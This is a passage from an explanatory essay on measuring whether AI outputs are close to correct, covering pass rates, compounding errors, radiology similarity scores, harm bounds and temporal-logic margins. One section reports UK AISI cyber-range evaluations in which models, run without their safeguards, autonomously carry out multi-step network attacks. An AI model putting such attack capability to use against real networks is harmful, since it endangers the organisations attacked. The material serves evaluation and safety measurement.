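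A pass rate estimates reliability under a single θ, the mix of cases in the test, so a higher pass rate can't establish that a program is more correct. Comparing individual results can sometimes show that it isn't. Suppose a new version of a model passes 930 of 1,000 cases where the old one passed 900. If it gained 50 cases and lost 20, it isn't more correct, and customers whose work resembles the lost 20 will be worse off. If it lost none, it might still have lost some outside the test. Khaireddine and colleagues know of no general method for proving that one program is more correct than another. They also criticise tools that rank attempted repairs by the number of tests passed, because such a count ranks any two programs, even when relative correctness does not.

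Language models need a slightly different definition because their outputs are partly random. Diallo and colleagues offer one for programs that may give several outputs for the same input. The better program must be able to give a right output on every input where the other can, and on those inputs it must not give any wrong output that the other cannot. This definition ignores how often each output occurs, so it is of little use for a language model, which can produce almost any text with some small probability. Comparing success rates on each input makes more sense. By the same argument as above, one model is at least as reliable as another under every θ exactly when its success rate is at least as high on every input.

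### Fixing 60% of the faults

Another way to measure progress towards a correct program is to count the faults developers have fixed. Al Blwi and colleagues mention an often-cited case in which developers repaired 60% of the faults in a product and the failure rate improved by only 3%. Their paper cites a 2012 article by Farooq and colleagues and a 2004 work by Ian Sommerville. Sommerville's standard textbook on software engineering credits the figure to a 1987 paper by Harlan Mills and colleagues, who worked on software at IBM.

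A team can fix most of a program's faults and still prevent few of its failures. Suppose a program has ten faults. Six of them cause 0.5% of its failures each, and the other four cause the remaining 97%. Fixing the first six removes 60% of the faults but only 3% of the failures. Real faults do vary this much. Edward Adams of IBM reported in 1984 that about a third of the faults in the company's products would each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of use.

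The 60% and 3% come from one case, and a team that first fixes the faults its users meet most often will do much better. But the case shows that the share of faults fixed can't be used as a measure of the failure rate. The same is true if a developer says it has fixed 60% of the prompts known to make a chatbot misbehave, since users may type some of those prompts every day and others never.

Fixing part of a fault can bring a program's text closer to a correct version and still make its results worse for some users. Khaireddine and colleagues describe a program that should add up the numbers in positions 1 to N of a list, but adds those in positions 0 to N − 1. It gives the right sum whenever the numbers in positions 0 and N are equal. If a programmer corrects only the starting position, the program is right only when the number in position N is zero, so a list that begins and ends with 5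 now gives a wrong sum where it gave the right one before. Correcting both positions makes the program right for every list.

### How small error rates compound

A program or a long task has many parts, and often all of them have to work. Meyer (2025), in *AI for software engineering*, repeats a calculation from Edsger Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970). If a system has N modules and each is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the whole system is correct with probability p^N. With p = 0.999 and 1,000 modules,

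0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37.

With 5,000 modules, the probability that all are correct is below 1%. The average share of correct modules is 99.9% in both cases, so a partial-credit score would be the same. For a 99% chance that all 1,000 modules are correct, each would need an error rate of about one in 100,000.

Meyer concludes that AI systems whose code is only probably correct can't build large, reliable systems on their own. He proposes that they also write formal specifications, and that proof tools check the code against them. A module proved this way has no errors relative to its specification, so no such errors can compound as modules are combined.

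The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nothing catches them. If errors always came together, with every module wrong in one system out of 1,000, 99.9% of systems would be entirely correct. Engineers can also catch errors by having three independent versions of each module vote on every result. A majority would then be wrong about three times in a million, and the chance that all 1,000 modules are right would rise from 37% to 99.7%. Voting helps less if the versions share mistakes, as they may when the same AI model writes them.

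Shaw and Kang argue in *tl;dr* that strict correctness is not a reasonable standard for generative models or for many conventional systems. Programmers often work out what they want while they write the program, and people may not agree on what a social problem is. Shaw and Kang would instead judge systems by whether they are fit for purpose, and require formal proof only where the stakes justify it. Where failures do little harm, they think it is enough to fix problems after they appear.

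Meyer accepts part of this. He thinks a medical image analyser is useful if it makes fewer mistakes than the best human experts, and that a demonstration for investors is acceptable even if it crashes on some inputs. He objects when it comes to professional software, including ordinary business systems, where he believes a program either works or is useless. Shaw and Kang would allow more exceptions there. But a program's uses can change after its developers have decided it is good enough. In her 2026 keynote, Shaw warned that successful products tend to take on new responsibilities, and that people should require more confidence in them as they do.

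A safety claim requires only the harmful errors to stay rare over a whole task. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps per task and gets one step in 1,000 wrong on average. If every wrong step did serious harm, 63% of its tasks would end in harm. If only one wrong step in 1,000 did, about 0.1% of tasks would, even though the share of correct steps is the same.

### Progress before the first success

Partial credit is more useful when people hope a model can't do the whole task. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test how well models can attack computer networks without human help, using simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network and requires 32 steps. With a budget of 10 million tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write), GPT-4o from August 2024 completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026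 completed 9.8. The best single run reached step 22. The pass rate stayed at zero throughout these 18 months, while the average number of steps rose almost sixfold.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range. According to AISI, it finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 with a larger token budget than before.

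A simple model shows why systems rarely complete a whole task until they are very reliable at each step. Suppose a task has 32 steps, each step succeeds with probability r, and a run ends at the first failure. The average number of steps completed is r + r² + … + r³², and the chance of finishing is r³². The third and fourth columns below are calculated from this model.

| Model tested | Average steps completed, of 32 | Success rate per step (r) | Predicted chance of finishing | Runs that finished |
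|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.7 | 0.63 | less than one in a million | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 10 million tokens | 9.8 | 0.91 | 5% | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6, up to 100 million tokens | 16 | 0.95 | 22% | none of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 0.98 | 46% | 3 of 10 |

The predictions are rough and probably too high, since real steps differ in difficulty and a few hard ones may stop most runs. But they show that a model that averages 16 steps may be close to its first success. Ten failed attempts are weak evidence that it can't finish, because they rule out only success rates above 26%. The average number of steps gave more reason to expect the result in April than the zeros alone did.

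AISI soon reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

The count of steps depends on how the designers divided the attack. A model could also stay at one step for a year, then finish the attack soon after getting past it. An average of 16 steps doesn't mean that a model can do half the damage of a full attack, since the early steps may do none. Partial credit can still be useful as a warning, because it is usually safer to overestimate a dangerous ability than to miss it, but in the medication example it made a dangerous assistant look nearly perfect.

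In December 2026, AISI published results from a harder range, Zero Energy. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy.

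These passes need qualification too. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats: the models ran without their usual safeguards, no human or AI team responded to the attack, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre therefore cautioned that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

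On this range, the pass rate went from zero with one model to 100% with the next. AISI had not built a set route into the network, so there was no fixed list of steps to count, unlike on "The Last Ones". To get an early warning from a test like this, the designers would have to choose intermediate goals that an attacker must reach whatever route it takes, and record how many each failed run achieved.

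## Measuring the distance between an output and a correct one

If the correct dose is 5 mg, an answer of 50 mg is further off than one of 5.05 mg, but a count of right and wrong parts treats the two errors alike. A distance measure can distinguish them if the tester chooses a suitable one. The tester can compare doses as quantities, as strings of characters or as pieces of English, and these measures can rank the same outputs in opposite orders.

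### Numbers, characters, words and vectors

For a quantity, the simplest distance is the difference between the output and the right value. An error of 5 mg means little for a drug that patients take by the gram and a lot for one they take by the milligram, so testers often divide by the right value:

relative error = |output − right value| / right value.

The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one into the other. Suppose the right dose in every order of the medication example is 5 mg. Assistant A's ten wrong orders contain "50 mg", which is one inserted zero away from "5 mg". Assistant B's fifty wrong orders contain "5.05 mg", which is three insertions away.

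| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong orders in 1,000 | 10 | 50 |
| Edit distance of each wrong order | 1 | 3 |
| Mean edit distance over all orders | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Relative error of each wrong order | 9 | 0.01 |
| Mean relative error over all orders | 0.09 | 0.0005 |

Assistant A is 15 times closer to correct than Assistant B by edit distance, but B is 180 times closer than A by relative error. Edit distance is a fair estimate of the typing needed to correct the orders, but it is unrelated to how much of the drug a patient receives.

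Relative error has weaknesses too. A tenfold overdose has a relative error of 9, while a tenfold underdose scores only 0.9 and a missed dose scores 1, even though missing a dose of insulin can also kill. The mean can hide rare disasters. A third assistant that wrote one tenfold overdose in 18,000 orders and got all the others right would have a mean relative error of 9/18,000 = 0.0005, the same as Assistant B's. In a hospital that writes 1,000 orders a day, it would write a tenfold overdose about every 18 days.

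Language models mostly produce prose, which testers often compare with a reference text by counting shared words. BLEU, a score developed for machine translation, measures how many of the output's words and short phrases also occur in the reference, with a penalty for outputs that are too short. If the reference is "No evidence of pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung), every word of "Evidence of pneumothorax" occurs in it, while "The lung has not collapsed" shares no words with it, even though only the second output has the right meaning.

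Embeddings are an attempt to compare meanings instead. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and its developers train it to give similar texts similar vectors. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cosine similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

It is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

### Programs that look right

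Researchers learned early on that a program's resemblance to a reference solution is a poor guide to whether it works. In 2021 they mostly scored AI-written code by matching it against such a solution. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They had OpenAI's Codex write many solutions to each problem, computed each solution's BLEU score against the reference, and ran the tests.

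Chen and colleagues plotted the BLEU scores of working and broken programs for four randomly chosen problems. The scores overlapped considerably, and broken programs often scored higher than working ones. This can easily happen with a program that should add 1 to each number in a list. Changing the plus sign in the reference solution to a minus sign makes it wrong on every non-empty list but leaves the rest of the text intact. A correct program written in a different style can share little text with the reference. The researchers concluded that a higher BLEU score may not mean that more programs work, and they judged Codex by running its code.

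### Harmful edits in medical reports

Medical reports can't be tested by running them, as code can, so similarity scores have lasted longer in medicine. Reports on X-rays and scans are a hard test for these scores because a single word can reverse a diagnosis. *RadSight* (2026) explains that word-overlap scores give all words equal weight. The scores barely change when "no evidence of" is left out, and they fall when a report uses "cardiomegaly" where the reference uses its synonym, "heart enlargement".

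Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ReEvalMed*, tested nine scores on 400 pairs of chest X-ray reports. In each pair, a language model had rewritten one aspect of an original report. Half of the rewrites contained an error that could change a patient's treatment, such as a 3 cm mass that became an 8 cm mass. The other half were harmless, such as a tube 0.9 cm from a landmark instead of 1 cm. Clinicians checked all the pairs. A good score should rate the harmless rewrites as closer to the original, but seven of the nine did the opposite. These are the averages for five of them, out of 100:

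| Score | What it compares | Harmful rewrites | Harmless rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Words and short phrases | 78.5 | 41.9 |
| ROUGE-L | Longest shared sequence of words | 87.9 | 66.0 |
| BERTScore | Embeddings of words | 97.3 | 93.0 |
| CheXbert | Labels for 14 chest conditions | 87.7 | 90.4 |
| GREEN | Errors listed by a language model | 74.3 | 74.8 |

For changes of size or distance, the harmful rewrites scored 99.1 on BERTScore and the harmless ones scored 93.8. For changes to a negation, the harmful rewrites scored 83.0 on BLEU and the harmless ones scored 24.9.

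The test's design explains part of this gap. In the harmful pairs, Li and colleagues kept much of the surrounding report text, which was the same in both versions, but in many of the harmless pairs they kept only the part that changed. Shared text raises any similarity score, so the comparison exaggerates how strongly these scores favour harmful errors. The high scores for the harmful rewrites are still realistic, because a single decisive error in a real report usually has many correct sentences around it.

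In a second test, the team rewrote four reports at five levels of severity. All the scores rose from a harmless factual slip to a single harmful error, and again from several harmful errors to a report that contradicts itself. Four reports is a very small sample, and the harmless slips again changed more words than the single harmful errors. But the pattern fits the simplest explanation, that these scores measure how much text has changed.

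### Numbers and negations in embeddings

Embeddings should do better than word counts because they are meant to represent meaning. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they capture the meaning of numbers. The test used 1,000 financial questions, such as who owns over 15% of a company, each with two answers that differed only in the number, such as 20% and 5%. A model passed if it placed the right answer closer to the question.

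Across 13 models and 18 ways of writing the numbers, the average pass rate was 54%, where chance is 50%. The best result was 74%, for one model on numbers such as 0.8. With four-digit numbers, the average was no better than chance. Deng and colleagues point out that this could matter in a hospital, where notes of a blood pressure of 120/80 and one of 180/110 are nearly identical in wording but describe a healthy patient and one at risk. The results show that the distance between embeddings is a bad guide to whether a number is the right one. They don't show that embeddings lose the digits, because the task requires a model to represent that 20 is more than 15, not just that the two numbers differ.

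Negation causes a similar problem. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) traces it to the usual definition of semantic similarity, which depends mainly on topic, so a note that a patient has a fever counts as similar to a note that the patient has none. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) reports the same weakness in two models that match text to sounds. In both, a description with a negation was at least as close to its opposite as to a paraphrase. In one model, switching between presence and absence moved the embedding only 12% as far as swapping one sound for another.

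*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examined models that match text to images and found that adding "not" shifts an embedding in a fairly consistent direction. Cosine similarity captures that shift poorly, so a different way of comparing the same vectors might detect negations more reliably.

### Comparing findings instead of wording

Newer methods compare reports fact by fact. *RadSEM* (2026) describes a method that splits both reports into short statements and gives no credit for pairing "effusion" with "no effusion", however similar they look. In *RadMatch*, Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026) use a language model to list every finding in both reports, pair the findings that concern the same thing, and grade each difference. Their main measure of distance is the number of significant errors, meaning errors on findings that call for treatment, follow-up or further tests, or that answer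 the question that prompted the scan.

The team tested the method on 300 CT reports, some with planted errors, that radiologists had also checked. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 means two rankings of the reports are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. For significant errors, agreement was 0.45 between the method and the radiologists, and 0.40 among the radiologists themselves. The radiologists agreed more, at 0.69, on the total number of errors in a report. Experts may therefore see the same differences but disagree about which ones matter, a problem that also affects harm weights.

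A report can contain few significant errors and still be unsafe to use. Corbière and colleagues compared a fixed template that describes every patient as normal with 13 models that write CT reports. In 38 of 41 runs across four datasets, the model made more significant errors than the template, by a statistically clear margin. The models found some of the disease, but they added even more findings that weren't in the reference reports. One model reported a hysterectomy in 86% of the patients whose reference report described a prostate.

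The template misses every tumour, yet by this measure it is closer to correct than most of the models. The team used it as a baseline because a radiologist might start a report by editing one. They did not suggest that a hospital could rely on it alone. The count adds missed diseases and false alarms together, though they harm patients in different ways.

### Whether reviewers overlook nearly correct outputs

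Many systems rely on a human reviewer to catch their errors, so it matters whether reviewers are more likely to miss an error when the output is almost right. The most direct evidence comes from AI reviewers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports a test in which researchers planted 357 errors, ranging from subtle to blatant, in papers on astrophysics and machine learning. Almost every system detected more of the blatant errors than the subtle ones. Three of the stronger systems caught between 57% and 73% of the subtle errors, while the weakest missed nearly all the errors, including the blatant ones.

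Human reviewers also miss many errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians checking AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues of 27 radiologists who rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced.

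Neither result compares slightly wrong outputs with very wrong ones, so they don't establish that people overlook slight errors more often. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Writing* argues that people will, because obvious errors are easy to catch while subtle ones can accumulate unnoticed, but it raises this as a concern and doesn't measure it.

If reviewers are more likely to miss errors that look plausible, a system can get closer to correct and become more dangerous. Suppose an old medical model makes 100 harmful errors a month, most of them absurd, and reviewers catch 90. A new model makes 40, all plausible, and reviewers catch 24. Harmful errors that reach patients rise from 10 to 16 a month, even though the new model has a better pass rate and its outputs are closer to correct on average.

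### When a small distance limits the harm

A small distance supports a safety claim if harm can't change much over a small distance. Let H(y) be the harm that output y does, and let d(y, y′) be the distance between outputs y and y′. The condition is that, for some fixed number L and every pair of outputs,

|H(y) − H(y′)| ≤ L × d(y, y′).

Harm is Lipschitz continuous if the difference in harm between any two outputs is at most a constant L times the distance between them. If a correct output does no harm, then an output at distance d from it does at most L × d harm.

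Whether the condition is useful depends on L. In the medication example, let H be the probability that an order kills the patient, and suppose that 50 mg is certain to be fatal. With edit distance, L must be at least 1, because the fatal order is one character away from the right one. The condition then puts the probability that "5.05 mg" kills the patient at no more than 3, which is useless to the hospital because no probability can exceed 1.

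Relative error is a better measure. If the risk of death rose in a straight line from 0 at the right dose to 1 at ten times that dose, L, the increase in risk per unit of relative error, would be 1/9, and a one percent overdose would carry a risk of at most about 0.1%. The real risk is probably much lower, since most patients tolerate small overdoses.

Some harms don't rise gradually. A drug might be harmless up to 20% above the right dose and fatal beyond that. Overdoses of 19.9% and 20.1% differ by 0.002 in relative error and by 1 in harm, so L must be at least 500. Pairs of doses closer to the threshold need a larger L, and no finite value works for all of them. The distance is still useful, because every dose less than 20% too high is safe. It is enough for a tester to know a region around the correct output in which harm doesn't jump. Pharmacologists can estimate such a region for many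 drugs. When distance is measured by word overlap, a radiology report has hardly any such region, because deleting "no" can be enough to cause a disaster.

The tester also has to show that large distances are rare, because the average only weakly limits how common they can be. By Markov's inequality, if the mean distance in use is m, the share of outputs at distance t or more can be as high as m/t. A tenfold overdose has a relative error of 9, so with a mean relative error of 0.0005, such overdoses could make up 0.0005/9 of all orders, or one in 18,000, the same rate as the third assistant above.

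### A proposal to regulate AI agents by similarity

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) proposes rules for AI agents based on the Lipschitz condition. Osogami is worried about agents that could cause human extinction or other irreversible catastrophes. Regulators can't wait for such failures and learn from them, so he suggests allowing only behaviour that is sufficiently similar to behaviour with a very good record.

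Let g(z) be an unknown function such that behaviour z is acceptable whenever g(z) is zero or less. The proposal assumes that g satisfies the condition with L = 1, which is always possible to arrange by rescaling the distance if some L works. Now suppose that a behaviour z₀ is clearly acceptable, with g(z₀) ≤ −ε. Then for any z within a distance ε of it,

g(z) ≤ g(z₀) + d(z, z₀) ≤ −ε + ε = 0,

so z is acceptable too.

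In the simplest version, z is the sequence of actions an agent takes without human supervision, and the distance between two sequences is the difference in their lengths. If experience shows that all sequences of up to 1,000 actions are clearly acceptable, regulators allow 1,001 before the agent must consult a human. If the longer sequences also prove safe over time, regulators can raise the limit again. Osogami compares this with rules based on the computing power used for training, where the reasoning is that models trained with 10²⁵ operations are probably acceptable if models trained with 10²⁴ have done no serious harm.

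The argument fails if a single action can be catastrophic. If the 1,001st action launches a nuclear weapon, the sequence is only one step longer than a safe one. Osogami acknowledges this and answers that designers must leave out any action that could be catastrophic on its own. He considers an agent unfit for deployment if its possible actions are too open-ended for anyone to check one by one. This rule is demanding because many current agents can run any command on a computer, and a single command can delete a company's records.

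Excluding dangerous single actions doesn't remove every jump, because harmless actions can be dangerous in combination. Switching off an alarm for maintenance and opening a valve may each be safe alone, but not one after the other. The proposal is meant to catch such combinations by extending sequences of actions slowly. But an agent with a choice of 100 actions at each step has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of 1,000 actions, and regulators could observe only a tiny share of them. The sequences they had accepted might already include a dangerous combination.

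Osogami also considers comparing a new agent's outputs with those of a trusted agent. A regulator could use the largest difference over all possible prompts or the average difference. Nobody can compute the largest, since there may be infinitely many prompts, and he thinks the average is unsuitable for extremely rare and extremely harmful events. He presents the whole scheme as a baseline for further research, with assumptions that need empirical support. The length of a sequence of actions doesn't measure how dangerous it is, but a limit on unsupervised actions may still be a sensible precaution, because longer sequences usually let an agent do more.

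### Close to which reference?

The distance also depends on the reference it is measured from. *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations* (Buda, Manganini and Primiero, 2025) describes a test for systems whose outputs vary. A system passes if the distance between its distribution of outputs and a reference distribution is below a threshold. The paper then discusses which reference to use and shows that one system can have several.

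Their example is a program that labels faces as male or female. Suppose its training pictures include only men with masculine features and women with feminine ones, and it is then given a picture of a man with feminine features. Whether its label is an error depends on the reference used. "Male" is right about the man but departs from the pattern in the training data, while "female" follows that pattern but is wrong about the man.

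Suppose someone asks an image generator for many pictures of nurses, and 80% of the pictures show women. With two categories, a common measure of the distance between distributions is the difference in percentage points.

| Reference | Women in the reference | Distance from the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Training pictures | 75% | 5 points |
| Nurses in the country | 90% | 10 points |
| Designer's ideal of equal numbers | 50% | 30 points |

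With a threshold of 15 points, the generator passes when measured against either of the first two references and fails against the third. With a threshold of 8, it passes only against the first. Testing more pictures would make the 80% figure more precise but wouldn't determine which reference is right.

An image generator's output can also be compared with the user's request. Buda and colleagues asked Microsoft's Bing Image Creator for a person holding a knife, and it produced cartoon characters, including a tomato, with wooden spoons. They attribute this to automatic measures against violent or biased pictures. The images were far from the request, but a designer who cared only about avoiding violence could call them a success.

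A reference can also be incomplete. Corbière and colleagues warn that a finding missing from a radiologist's report may still be real. They checked how much this could affect their result for CT models. On two of the datasets, even in the most favourable run, 43% to 69% of the unsupported findings would have to be correct for the model to match the template. Gaps in the references are therefore unlikely to explain the whole result on those datasets.

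### Miller's weather example

Even when everyone agrees on the reference, the way they describe it can determine which output is closer. Philosophers discovered this while trying to explain how one false theory can be closer to the truth than another. They wanted an explanation because science seems to make progress even though many of its theories turn out to be false.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tells the story in its entry on truthlikeness. In 1974 Pavel Tichý suggested counting a theory's errors about basic facts. Suppose that the weather is in fact hot, rainy and windy, and that three people make different forecasts:

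| | Hot? | Rainy? | Windy? | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | yes | yes | yes | |
| Forecast A | no | yes | yes | 1 |
| Forecast B | no | no | yes | 2 |
| Forecast C | no | no | no | 3 |

Forecast A looks closest to the truth. David Miller objected that this depends on the choice of words. He defined two new ones. Weather is "Minnesotan" if it is both hot and rainy or neither, and "Arizonan" if it is both hot and windy or neither. Here are the same forecasts in the new vocabulary:

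| | Hot? | Minnesotan? | Arizonan? | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | yes | yes | yes | |
| Forecast A | no | no | no | 3 |
| Forecast B | no | yes | no | 2 |
| Forecast C | no | yes | yes | 1 |

Now Forecast C is closest and Forecast A is furthest away, although the forecasts and the weather haven't changed. Defining the new words as combinations of the old ones doesn't show that the new words are more artificial, because someone who grew up with them could define "rainy" as "both hot and Minnesotan or neither", which has exactly the same form.

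The main reply is that some descriptions are privileged. On this view, "hot", "rainy" and "windy" pick out real features of the world, and "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan" do not, so only errors about the first three should count. A philosopher who takes this view might treat the basic terms of physics as the best guide to which features are real.

Critics answer that we often don't know which features are the real ones. If we learn only that it is raining, we can't conclude that Forecast A is closer to the truth than Forecast B unless we already know that rain is one of them. Defenders can respond that evidence may also help identify the real features, for example by showing which ones play a part in causing things.

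Tichý replied differently. He denied that the two vocabularies describe the same possibilities, because forecasts that are close together in one are far apart in the other. That removes the contradiction, but it leaves people with different vocabularies unable to agree on who is closer to the truth. To avoid this, a defender must say that some vocabularies are better than others, which leads back to the first reply.

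Miller's argument is about theories, and applying it to AI is an inference. But a similar reversal can happen in a medication order. Suppose the right order is 10 mg twice a day, a total of 20 mg a day. One assistant writes 5 mg four times a day, and another writes 10 mg four times a day.

| | Dose | Times a day | Daily total | Errors in dose and times | Errors in total and times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
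| Right order | 10 mg | 2 | 20 mg | | |
| First assistant | 5 mg | 4 | 20 mg | 2 | 1 |
| Second assistant | 10 mg | 4 | 40 mg | 1 | 2 |

The second assistant looks closer to correct if the form has fields for the dose and the number of times a day, while the first looks closer if the fields are the daily total and the number of times a day. Both forms contain enough information to work out the whole order.

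A safety tester can choose between them by asking which features cause harm, which is a better basis than Miller's forecasters had. For a drug that builds up in the body, the daily total probably matters most, and the second assistant has doubled it. For a drug that is dangerous mainly in large single doses, the amount per dose matters more, and neither assistant has exceeded the correct amount.

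## Measuring the distance from a formal rule

Many safety rules allow more than one correct output. A driverless car can keep a safe gap behind the car in front in many ways, so a tester has no single correct drive to compare it with. The tester can still measure how far the car stayed from breaking the rule. Engineers do this with temporal logics, which are formal languages for rules about behaviour over time, such as "always keep a gap of at least 2 m".

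### How a rule returns a margin

Temporal logics originally gave only a yes or a no on whether a signal obeys a rule. In *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, Fainekos and Pappas (2009) drew two signals that both obey the rule "if the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within 2 time units". One obeys it comfortably, but the other obeys it so narrowly that a little noise makes it break the rule. A yes or no doesn't distinguish the two, so Fainekos and Pappas replaced it with a number that is positive if the signal obeys the rule and negative if it doesn't, and whose size is the margin by which the signal obeys or breaks it.

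Fainekos and Pappas worked in a language called metric temporal logic. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, gave equivalent definitions for signal temporal logic (STL), where every basic statement compares a measured quantity with a threshold. Most later work uses STL and calls the margin "robustness". The rules for computing it are short:

| Statement | Margin |
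|---|---|
| x is at least c | x − c |
| not A | the margin of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | the smaller of the two margins |
| A or B | the larger of the two margins |
| always A | the smallest margin of A at any time in the period |
| eventually A | the largest margin of A at any time in the period |

Suppose a car records gaps of 6.0, 4.1, 2.3 and 3.0 m. For the rule "always keep a gap of at least 2 m",

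margin = min(6.0 − 2, 4.1 − 2, 2.3 − 2, 3.0 − 2) = 0.3 m.

For the rule "reach a gap of at least 5 m at some point", the margin is the largest of 1.0, −0.9, −2.7 and −2.0, which is 1.0 m. Joining the two rules with "and" gives a margin of 0.3 m. If the third gap had been 1.7 m, the first rule's margin would have been −0.3 m and the car would have broken that rule.

A margin of exactly zero does not show whether the signal satisfies the rule, as *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) notes. The signal is then on the boundary, and the calculation does not record whether the rule allows the boundary itself.

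### What the margin guarantees

If a recorded behaviour has a margin r above zero, any other behaviour that differs from it by less than r at every instant is mathematically guaranteed to obey the rule too. In the example, if every gap changes by less than 0.3 m, the smallest gap is still above 2 m. The same holds for more complicated rules, because the smallest or largest of a set of numbers can't change by more than the largest change in any one of them. The margin therefore satisfies the bounded-change condition from the previous section, with L = 1.

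This is useful when measurements are imprecise. If the car's distance sensor is accurate to within 0.2 m, the true gaps at those four moments also obeyed the rule. Fainekos and Pappas suggest a more ambitious use. If engineers can show that a type of disturbance always shifts a system's behaviour by less than the margin, one recorded run is enough to show that every run under such disturbances obeys the rule.

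The calculated margin can be smaller than the true distance to a violation. Fainekos and Pappas give the example of a signal that stays at 0 under the rule "always between −1 and 2, or between −2 and 1". The rule allows everything between −2 and 2, so the true distance is 2, but the calculation gives max(1, 1) = 1. If the tester writes the same rule as "always above −2 and below 2", the calculation gives 2. Underestimating the distance is the safer error, but two testers can get different margins for the same behaviour if they word the rule differently. Fainekos and Pappas prove that the calculated margin is exact when the behaviour obeys the rule and the rule uses only "and" and "always".

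The readings also don't show what happened between them. If the car took readings one second apart and the gap can change by up to 2 m per second, the gap could have fallen to 1.65 m between the last two readings. To rule this out, the tester needs readings close enough together and a known limit on how fast the quantity can change.

The guarantee covers behaviours that resemble the recorded one, but a similar situation doesn't always lead to a similar behaviour. If fog makes the car's vision system miss a vehicle ahead, the gaps may differ from the recorded ones by several metres, so the guarantee from a 0.3 m margin on a clear day doesn't apply. For simple mechanical systems, engineers can sometimes calculate how much the behaviour changes with the conditions. This is much harder for a neural network, where a tiny change in the input can change the output completely. A safety claim also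 needs a probability, which the margin doesn't provide.

### Margins in time

A margin measured in metres or degrees may not show that a system almost missed a deadline. *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification* (Akazaki and Hasuo, 2015) uses the example of a rule that an airbag must operate within 10 milliseconds of heavy braking. The airbag is either on or off, which the logic represents as 1 or −1. An airbag that operates after 1 millisecond therefore gets the same margin, 1, as one that operates after 9.99 milliseconds.

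Donzé and Maler therefore define a second margin, which measures how far events can shift in time before the verdict changes. By this measure, the first airbag has 9 milliseconds to spare and the second has 0.01. Donzé and Maler also combine the two margins, because a system may have plenty of time to reach a low threshold but very little to reach a high one.

### How far a whole system can change

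The margins discussed so far each describe one recorded run. Two other methods compare entire systems, using a model that lists every state a system can be in and every move it can make.

*Simulation Distances* (Černý, Henzinger and Radhakrishna, 2010) describes the comparison as a game. One player makes the moves of the actual system, and the other must match each one with a move the specification allows. When there is no matching move, the second player can cheat for a penalty of 1. The distance is the average penalty per move in an endless game when both players play as well as they can.

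Their example uses strings of letters, but it also works for an agent that may take at most two actions in a row before it asks a human for approval. If the agent never asks, the second player matches two actions, cheats on the third, and then starts counting again, so the distance is 1/3. If the agent asks after every third action, each cycle has four moves, one of which requires cheating, so the distance is 1/4.

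These numbers measure how often a system breaks its specification, and they are a poor guide to safety. The agent that never consults anyone scores only slightly worse than the one that asks one step late. An agent that breaks the rule once and then obeys it forever has a distance of zero, even if that one action deleted a company's records. Černý and colleagues also define a version that gives more weight to early errors, but in that version a disaster counts for less the later it happens.

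They define two further distances, coverage and robustness. Coverage measures how much of the permitted behaviour a system leaves out, so an agent that asks before every action would score perfectly on correctness but worse on coverage. Robustness measures how often a system can make an unexpected error without breaking its specification. For example, a transmitter that sends every bit three times can tolerate one wrong copy in three if the receiver takes a majority vote.

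Henzinger and Otop (2013), in *From Model Checking to Model Measuring*, turn this kind of robustness into a general problem. Given a model M, a specification P and a distance d between models, they look for the stability radius, which is the largest r such that

every model M′ with d(M, M′) < r satisfies P.

One of their examples is the exchange of three messages that opens an internet connection. In the original model, every message arrives. The distance to another model is the number of messages that can get lost in it. If the exchange still finished after two losses but not after three, the radius would be 3.

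To compute the radius, Henzinger and Otop combine two simple machines that read a system's behaviour step by step. One accepts only behaviours that violate the specification, and the other adds up a penalty for each departure from the original model. The radius is the smallest total penalty among behaviours that both accept, and a computer can find it in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the machines. They also convert the radius to a scale from 0 to 1, on which a radius of 3 becomes about 0.94, though this doesn't mean the system works 94% of the time.

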